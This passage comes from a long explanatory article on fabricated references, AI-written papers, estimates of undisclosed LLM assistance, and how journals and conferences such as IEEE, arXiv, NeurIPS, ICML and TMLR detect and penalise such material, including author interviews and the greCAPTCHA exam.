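Language models may also learn the false reference, since developers train them on open-access papers. A model that has seen an invented title in several papers is more likely to repeat it consistently, and asking twice would then not expose it.

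Fabricated references also appear in the articles that doctors use to keep up with research. Topaz's team found them in 16.7 per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that the affected papers included 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trials.

The danger of a fabricated reference in a systematic review depends on where it appears. Reviewers need data from each trial they combine, and they can't extract data from a nonexistent paper unless someone invents the data too. A fabricated reference in the introduction doesn't affect the combined result, but it may still lead a guideline committee to believe that a treatment has more support than it does. None of the audits shows how often fabricated references have changed a guideline or a patient's treatment.

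False references also harm the people they name. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Most people named in such citations probably never find out. On arXiv, hallucinated references that matched a real researcher tended to name prominent ones, who had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

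Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Publishers had retracted or corrected the other 45 or so, but none because of the fake references, according to Rock-Torcivia. Some of the inaction may be because many affected papers were recent and their publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit.

A publisher can act quickly once somebody complains. Cabanac reported the false reference to his work in January 2026, and the *International Dental Journal* corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors said that the reference came from ChatGPT, had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. A correction seems enough in such a case, but not for the paper with 18 invented references, because so many suggest that its authors had not read much of the literature they were comparing.

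Editors make the mistake too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by the editors of a higher-education journal were faulty or did not exist.

### AI-written papers that passed peer review

A paper with an invented reference may still report real research by people. The evidence includes far fewer papers written entirely by AI systems, and the best-known success among them is less impressive than it sounds.

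In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers generated by its system The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose rating scale Analemma borrowed. Sakana says the organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as arranged.

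Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a main conference, and they often accept preliminary work. Sakana put the usual acceptance rate at 60% to 70% for workshops and 20% to 30% for main conferences, and judged that none of its three papers would have met the main conference's standard. If each paper had a 60% chance of acceptance, like an ordinary workshop submission, the chance of at least one getting in would be 94%. One acceptance out of three therefore does not show that the system was even as good as the workshop's usual authors.

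The AI wrote the code and text and ran the experiments, but Sakana's staff supplied the workshop's theme and chose the three papers from a larger set. This choice matters because a system that writes one decent paper in 20 will look much better if someone else discards the other 19. The company found citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

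Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes AI-generated papers as a turning point that could speed up discovery or flood science with mediocre work. The workshop paper is better evidence for the second possibility, because it shows that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers find acceptable at a venue with a fairly low bar, when people choose what to submit.

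*Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim on a published physics paper containing an incorrect idea from an AI. Oppenheim took a while to realise that it was nonsense. He expects more papers to pass review because they look technically correct and use sophisticated mathematics that makes their results seem impressive. One case doesn't show how often reviewers miss such papers.

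No one knows how many undisclosed AI-written papers have passed review. Checking for invented references catches only the careless cases, and a paper like Skuse's second one, with real references and a plausible study, would not appear in any of the audits above.

### Authorship for sale at IEEE conferences

IEEE has had trouble with fraudulent papers since long before chatbots existed. In a 2026 study, Anna Abalkina and colleagues matched 2,062 advertised paper titles to IEEE conference papers. The advertisers offered to sell places in the papers' author lists to people who had no part in the research.

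Matching titles is a sensible way to study this trade, because a buyer's name on a paper looks like any other name. The method misses any paper whose title the seller changed after advertising it, which makes the count too low, but it may occasionally match two unrelated papers that share a generic title. An advertisement also doesn't prove that every author paid, since some may have done the work without knowing that a colleague was selling places.

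The study is not evidence about AI writing, because either a person or a model may have written a paper whose authorship is for sale. Such a paper's experiments and references may also be real. Skuse's chatbot paper, by contrast, contained invented research but was submitted under the name of the person who produced it. A reference checker would catch many chatbot papers but few purchased ones, and checking authors' identities would have found no problem with Skuse's paper.

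Retraction Watch (2023) reported that IEEE had retracted 400 conference papers at once the year before and thousands in earlier years, a sizeable share of all the retractions in Retraction Watch's database. High numbers are hard to interpret, because a publisher that investigates thoroughly will retract more papers than one that ignores complaints. But these retractions do show that thousands of papers that should not have been published got through the checks at IEEE's conferences.

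One example, from a 2021 conference, was supposedly a survey of machine-learning tools for detecting lung cancer. Its abstract was incoherent, and it used "arbitrary backwoods" for "random forest", a standard machine-learning method. Phrases like this usually come from software that swaps words for synonyms to hide copying. Chatbots can rewrite a passage in fluent English, which makes such software unnecessary, so one of the easiest signs of a bad paper to spot is likely to disappear.

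These conferences have their own organisers and reviewers, so their record is a poor guide to how IEEE Access screens papers now. The record is more relevant to the integrity manager's warning, because it shows that IEEE had a large problem with unreliable papers before ChatGPT.

### How many papers show signs of AI use

Skuse's article uses two much larger numbers: 57% of papers from 2025 show the influence of language models, and for every paper that discloses AI use, about 40 show signs of undisclosed use. These numbers come from real studies, but they don't measure fabricated research.

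Kyle Siler analysed 7.3 million articles published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. He identified 228 words that became sharply more common after 2022 and scored each article on how often it used them. He estimated that 12% of articles showed signs of AI influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025. These estimates cover only the four publishers and include any degree of AI influence, from slight changes in wording to articles that a model wrote almost entirely.

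*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate. It examined 1.19 million papers from PMC and found signs of AI assistance in an estimated 77% of those from 2025, rising to 89% in December.

Their method starts from a word such as "these", which models use more often than people do. Let q be the share of papers that now contain the word, and p the share that would contain it if nobody used a model. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated p by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. If a fraction β of papers had AI assistance, and a share r of those contain the word, then

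q = (1 − β)p + βr

and therefore

β = (q − p)/(r − p)

Nobody knows r, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts had AI assistance.

Counting a single word gives a weak lower bound because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted the papers that contained at least one word from a larger group. Nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain one of these words, so r is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true value. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true value.

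They argue that Siler's 57% is too low because his method assumes that people and models use the marker words at entirely separate rates, when the rates overlap. Their own estimate is too high if people have picked up the models' vocabulary, and too low if authors delete telltale words. The uncertainty about p affects all such studies. telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, discusses a similar analysis that found AI assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers. Its authors acknowledge that since November 2022 nobody has been able to observe what scientists would write without language models.

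The ratio of 40 to 1 comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, and applies only to the first quarter of 2025. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by that quarter, so a ratio of 40 implies that about 17% of papers had signs of AI use. If the true share were Siler's 57%, the ratio would be about 130 to 1.

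He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form instead, which would make the ratio too high. They also could not tell whether an author had used AI to generate the content or only to correct grammar, which many journals allow, so the 40 papers cannot all be counted as misconduct.

Geographic differences suggest that much AI use is help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries had AI assistance, compared with 72% from elsewhere. Signs of AI use were also less common in methods sections than in discussion sections (32% of passages compared with 68%, in samples of equal length from December 2025).

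Topaz's team and Holzwarth and colleagues both used PMC, so the two sets of estimates can be roughly combined. If every 2025 paper with a fabricated reference was also AI-assisted, about one in 350 AI-assisted papers contained a fabrication that Topaz's team could detect. With the higher rate from Nature's reporters, the figure would be about one in 47. Either way, the great majority of AI-assisted papers have no known invented references.

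Kobak is more concerned about results sections because models can invent data, and 58% of these sections showed signs of AI use in December 2025. In *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, 王 (2026) also quotes Andrew Gray of University College London, who points out that a paper a model has only polished has much the same vocabulary as one it wrote entirely.

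## Rules on AI use, penalties and other ways to check authors

IEEE lets authors use AI-generated material if they disclose it. Under IEEE's *Submission and Peer Review Policies*, authors must name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain how much they relied on it. The disclosure goes in the acknowledgements and covers text, images and code, according to 林. IEEE Access' *Submission Guidelines* also require every section with AI-generated text to cite the system that wrote it.

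Authors who use AI only to edit or correct grammar don't have to disclose it, though IEEE recommends that they do. It also advises them to leave the reference list out of such edits, because the tool may make unwanted changes. A garbled reference could therefore come from AI editing, even if the author didn't ask a chatbot for references.

Human authors are responsible for every error, however much of the manuscript AI produced. RAMS's *IEEE Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Manuscript Preparation*, a summary for an engineering conference, calls this responsibility "full and sole". An AI system can't be an author because a journal can't hold it accountable. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) lists Science, ICLR and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) among the bodies that exclude AI authors.

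Reviewers have much less freedom to use AI than authors do. IEEE Access forbids them to give a public AI platform any information from a manuscript to generate text for a review. It treats this as a breach of confidentiality, on the grounds that AI systems generally learn from what users enter. IEEE Photonics Society's *What's New in IEEE Publications* also rules out private AI systems, so a reviewer who runs a model on their own computer would break that version of the rule but perhaps not the IEEE Access one. Reviewers also shouldn't put a manuscript through plagiarism software or an AI detector themselves, but should contact the journal if they suspect something.

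### Which rules the two manuscripts would have broken

Skuse had permission for his test, so he broke no rules. Anyone who submitted the chatbot paper without permission would have committed data fabrication, which IEEE defines as inventing, altering or omitting data and lists as misconduct. Disclosing that ChatGPT wrote the results section wouldn't have helped, because the paper would still have reported an experiment that never happened. The author would also have broken the journal's rule to check each reference for accuracy.

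The clearest violation in the FARS paper is the missing disclosure, since Skuse deleted the notice that an automated system had produced the manuscript. The journal has no published rule against a reference list full of preprints. The meaningless labels suggest that nobody checked the figures, which would also violate the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Policy on Using Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Under that policy, authors who submit to the society's journals confirm that they have verified any AI-generated visual content and tested any code.

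IEEE Access considers it a breach of publishing ethics to list someone who does not meet the requirements for authorship, and Skuse had supplied little more than a topic. If he doesn't qualify and FARS can't, the paper has no eligible author. IEEE's disclosure rule doesn't limit how much of a paper AI may write, but the authorship rule assumes that a person did the research. Restoring the deleted notice would therefore have fixed the disclosure problem but not the authorship one.

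### Penalties for fabricated citations

arXiv has the toughest penalty. In mid-May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who heads its computer science section, announced that if a submission contained conclusive evidence that its authors had not checked a model's output, all of them would lose the right to post there for a year. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives two examples of such evidence: hallucinated references and remarks by a chatbot left in the text. Rock-Torcivia mentions published papers containing "regenerate response" and "my knowledge cutoff", phrases that are hard to explain unless they were copied from a chatbot.

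The Decoder reports that NeurIPS and ICLR both treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper. At NeurIPS, a single one is enough, according to The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026). "Grounds for" leaves the organisers some discretion, and someone still has to decide which errors count. GPTZero, which audited the NeurIPS papers, had a person confirm each citation its software flagged. It excluded spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a human could plausibly have made. This is a sensible standard of proof, but GPTZero set it, not NeurIPS.

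IEEE Access may immediately reject a submission that breaks its guidelines. If an article cites retracted papers, the journal normally asks the author to remove those references, and rejects the article only if the retraction affects its validity. The most severe decision IEEE Access describes is a rejection that permanently bars the author from resubmitting the same article, though the author can still send it to another journal.

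机器之心 mentions no way to appeal against arXiv's ban, and The Decoder mentions none for the conferences. The obvious way for an author to contest an accusation of fabricating a citation is to produce the cited work. 林 also points to COPE's advice that an editor must take part in any decision to accept or reject a paper, which would at least give the author a person to send the work to.

All these penalties come close to strict liability, which holds authors responsible for a fault whether or not they intended it. There is a good case for this, because editors can rarely prove intent and authors can look up a reference in a minute. Someone who read a paper carefully can miss its later retraction, but an author who cites a nonexistent paper can't have read it. Excusing ignorance would also reward authors for not checking their references.

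The argument is weaker when the author did read a real paper and an editing tool garbled its details, leaving a reference that may look just like an invented one. It is also weaker for co-authors. Suppose a researcher signs five papers a year, each with five co-authors, and each co-author has a 0.5% chance per paper of letting an invented reference through. If nobody checks anyone else's work, the researcher has a 12% chance of signing at least one such paper that year (1 − 0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.12). Dietterich would presumably reply that this is why every author should check the list.

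False alarms matter more as the penalty grows. In its record month arXiv received 26,000 submissions, a pace of 312,000 a year. If its moderators wrongly found conclusive evidence in one of every 10,000, they would make about 31 such mistakes a year and punish roughly 125 innocent people, assuming four authors per paper.

A fairer system would require stronger proof for harsher penalties. One confirmed fabrication seems enough to reject a paper, because the authors can correct the paper and submit it elsewhere. A year's ban should require more, such as several fabrications or a leftover chatbot remark, and the authors should get a few days to respond first.

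The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has already punished people on a large scale, though for AI-written reviews and not for citations. It hid watermarks in the PDFs it sent out to catch reviewers who had agreed to, or been assigned, a rule against using language models but uploaded papers to one anyway. The organisers checked about 800 flagged reviews by hand and then rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible, including papers with innocent co-authors. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, calls this absurd for a conference with more than 33,000 submissions, because a more onerous process pushes people to hand more of the work to models. The hand checks are the part most worth copying, though that criticism may be right.

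### Asking authors about their own papers

Another way to test whether authors can answer for a paper is to talk to them. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tried this while serving as editor in chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) from 14 to 28 August 2026. According to 机器之心, the journal's submissions had tripled in a year, and single-author submissions had risen thirteenfold. It was rejecting about 53% of papers before review, up from 6% in 2023.

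Shah informally picked ten papers that were already headed for rejection and invited their authors to a conversation. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up. The other seven papers had authors ranging from undergraduates to university teachers.

He asked basic questions about the problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant and what results it claimed. He also asked detailed questions about particular expressions, theoretical results and choices in the design of the experiments.

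Only one paper had authors who could answer every question. Three others had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The last three papers each had a single author who couldn't answer even the basic questions. Two of those authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the text supported key results in the abstract. Another author, explaining an analysis, unknowingly described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

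Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and the AI-text detector Pangram rated both "100% AI". These ratings are plausible but not conclusive. When NeurIPS ran Pangram on its position papers, the share scoring between 90% and 100% fell from 42.7% to 12.7% after the organisers changed how much text the detector examined at a time.

Shah rejected all ten papers. Only one paper's authors had answered every question, but that paper had a major error in one of its main conclusions. They acknowledged the error, and Shah let them resubmit after correcting it.

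Three failures out of seven is 43%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. Three more authors or teams never spoke to Shah, so between three and six of the ten could have failed the basic questions. More importantly, Shah chose only papers that already looked bad, so the trial provides little evidence about TMLR's submissions in general and none about how often people who wrote good papers would fail the questions. Nerves or limited English could also make someone look ignorant of their own work.

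The conversations for eight papers, including the one whose author didn't appear, took Shah 20 to 25 hours, or about three hours per paper. He used a language model to help him read the papers in time. He objected only to authors who could not account for what they had signed, not to AI itself.

### An exam in place of an interview

Shah and three colleagues have since built an automated version called greCAPTCHA, named after the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The author uploads a manuscript with a description of their own contribution, a language model writes questions about that part, and the author answers under supervision. The author has to pick the correct version of a reported fact, give the reason for a choice that the manuscript doesn't justify, explain a background concept, and name a condition under which the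 method would fail.

Payan and colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers and another 15 for eight questions about an unfamiliar paper they had received a day earlier. The scores separated the two with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions barely distinguished the two (AUC 0.595) because participants could search the PDF for the answers. One participant had an AI explain the entire unfamiliar paper and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

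That comparison isn't quite the one a journal needs, because the participants had no career at stake in the unfamiliar paper and didn't know exactly what the system was for. Somebody hoping to publish an AI-written paper would have weeks to study it. Skuse, who knew the subject, might well pass if tested on either manuscript. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence, so even an excellent score wouldn't have shown that the study in the chatbot paper was imaginary.

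The exam can also fail genuine authors. 机器之心 gives a minimum error rate of about 20%, which could mean that one real author in five fails. Suppose a journal tests 1,000 authors, of whom 100 don't understand their papers. If the exam catches all 100 but also fails a fifth of the other 900, it wrongly fails 180 people, more than it catches. If the journal selected its 1,000 candidates so well that half didn't understand their papers, the exam would catch 500 and wrongly fail 100. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a bad result as proof of a violation, and they want authors to be able to contest it. Some participants complained of rigid grading, including one who objected to being marked wrong about something they had designed themselves.

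TMLR will start using the system in January 2027. Its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that authors of selected submissions will have to take the automated interview before their papers go to full review. Shah is an editor in chief of the journal and helped develop the exam, so an independent evaluation would be especially useful.

### The remedies raised in Skuse's article

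Skuse's article raises three other remedies: automated checks of reproducibility and statistics, records that prove how a result was obtained, and reviewers who judge a paper's importance instead of looking for errors.

A reproducibility check means running the authors' code on their data to see whether it produces the reported numbers. A journal that required this would have stopped the chatbot paper immediately, since there was no study to rerun. The FARS paper might well have passed, unless its numbers differed from the code's output, a fault that reviewers found in other FARS papers. A paper can also pass this check even if its code tests the wrong thing.

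Statistical checks require only the manuscript. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Software can run such checks with very little computation, and they might expose numbers that a chatbot made up without doing the arithmetic. They would be less useful for a simulation of light pulses, where almost any decimal is possible.

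Repeating the final calculations of a FARS paper should cost less than producing the paper, which took about $1,120 on average, but few journals could afford to rerun a study that needed a large computing cluster. TMLR has tried a cheaper approach since July, when it announced that every submission would receive an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. The AI review considers only whether clear and accurate evidence supports the conclusions, and a human editor still makes the decision. However, the AI only reads the paper, which is a weaker test than running the code.

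Records of how a result was obtained would include raw data, code and logs. The chatbot paper would have failed this check too, but only if somebody inspected the records closely, because a chatbot can invent a log file as easily as a results table. Records are much harder to fake when they come from a source outside the author's control, such as a laboratory instrument or a computing centre that timestamps each file. FARS would do well on this test because it saves its files automatically, which many human researchers don't do.

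A list of prompts is a simpler record. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Is it OK for AI to write science papers?* (2025) proposes that authors disclose their prompts and exactly how they used AI, and describes a writing tool with this disclosure built in. Skuse's 20-odd prompts would have exposed the chatbot paper at once if they included a request for results and no data to base them on, but an author who wanted to deceive the journal would leave that prompt out.

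Such records take time for authors to keep and for editors to read. IEEE authors can already upload datasets for free to its repository, IEEE DataPort, but uploading is optional. The best trial so far is probably Analemma's own evaluation of FARS, where access to the logs helped reviewers spot untraceable results, but the evaluation took 55 people.

Reviewers asked to concentrate on importance would not have caught either paper's actual faults. A reviewer who assumed someone else had verified the chatbot paper's experiment would have been more likely to approve it. The FARS paper might have been rejected as unimportant, since reviewers gave the system's other papers their lowest marks for contribution.

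There is still a case for having reviewers judge only scientific quality. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an editor who has encountered such submissions points out that editors and reviewers are good at judging quality but have no particular skill at spotting fakes. The change would add no burden of its own, but it would remove a safeguard, so it makes sense only once the other checks work. TMLR is moving in this direction. It became known for asking only whether the evidence supported the claims, and now it has an AI reviewer for that question and plans to demand more ambitious work from its authors. Its editors will regard research as a class project if a few generic prompts to an AI agent could produce it. Skuse's FARS paper would probably fail to meet that standard even if every number in it was right.

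### Does it matter who wrote the paper?

One position is that a paper's origin matters less than whether its results are reliable and reproducible. A correct simulation of a soliton is equally correct whether a physicist or FARS ran it, and a p-hacked result is useless even if it comes from an experienced professor. This position also avoids the need to detect AI writing. Scientific American describes the AI system Zochi. Its maker, Intology, says a paper by Zochi passed peer review for the main proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference. Human researchers verified the results before submission. If they did that properly, readers seem to have lost nothing by having a machine do the rest.

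The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, rejects this view of what research is for. It argues that the value of science lies in the human understanding it creates, and that papers are only a way to share knowledge. By that standard, a correct paper that nobody understood, including the person who signed it, would add little. The course also says that language models work with words, not with the phenomena scientists investigate. That description fits Skuse's chatbot paper well, but not FARS, which tests its ideas by running code.

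The origin of some kinds of paper clearly matters. NeurIPS requires position papers, which argue for an opinion, to be substantially written by people. Pangram gave 273 of the 971 submitted in 2026 a score of 100% AI. An opinion is interesting partly because somebody holds it and will defend it, while a measurement doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

The more practical reply is that checking a paper takes labour that generating it does not. FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours. At the rate of Shah's conversations, which didn't include rerunning any code, one editor would need between 415 and 519 hours, or 10 to 13 working weeks, to question an author about each of them. Judging every paper purely on its results works if someone has time to check whether the results are right. When nobody does, an editor has to rely on quicker clues, and it helps to know whether a person spent a year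 on an experiment or a machine spent a day.

This is the best argument for disclosure, but if editors look harder at papers that disclose AI use, authors have an incentive to hide it. Undisclosed use already appears far more common than disclosed use.

A journal can limit how much each person submits without having to determine whether AI wrote the papers. Since 1 July, someone who submits only single-author papers to TMLR may submit two a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. If TMLR had counted each nine-author paper as one-ninth of a paper per author, the second person could have submitted 18, which would have encouraged people to add names. Active reviewers get double the allowance. Skuse's two manuscripts would have used up his allowance for the year.
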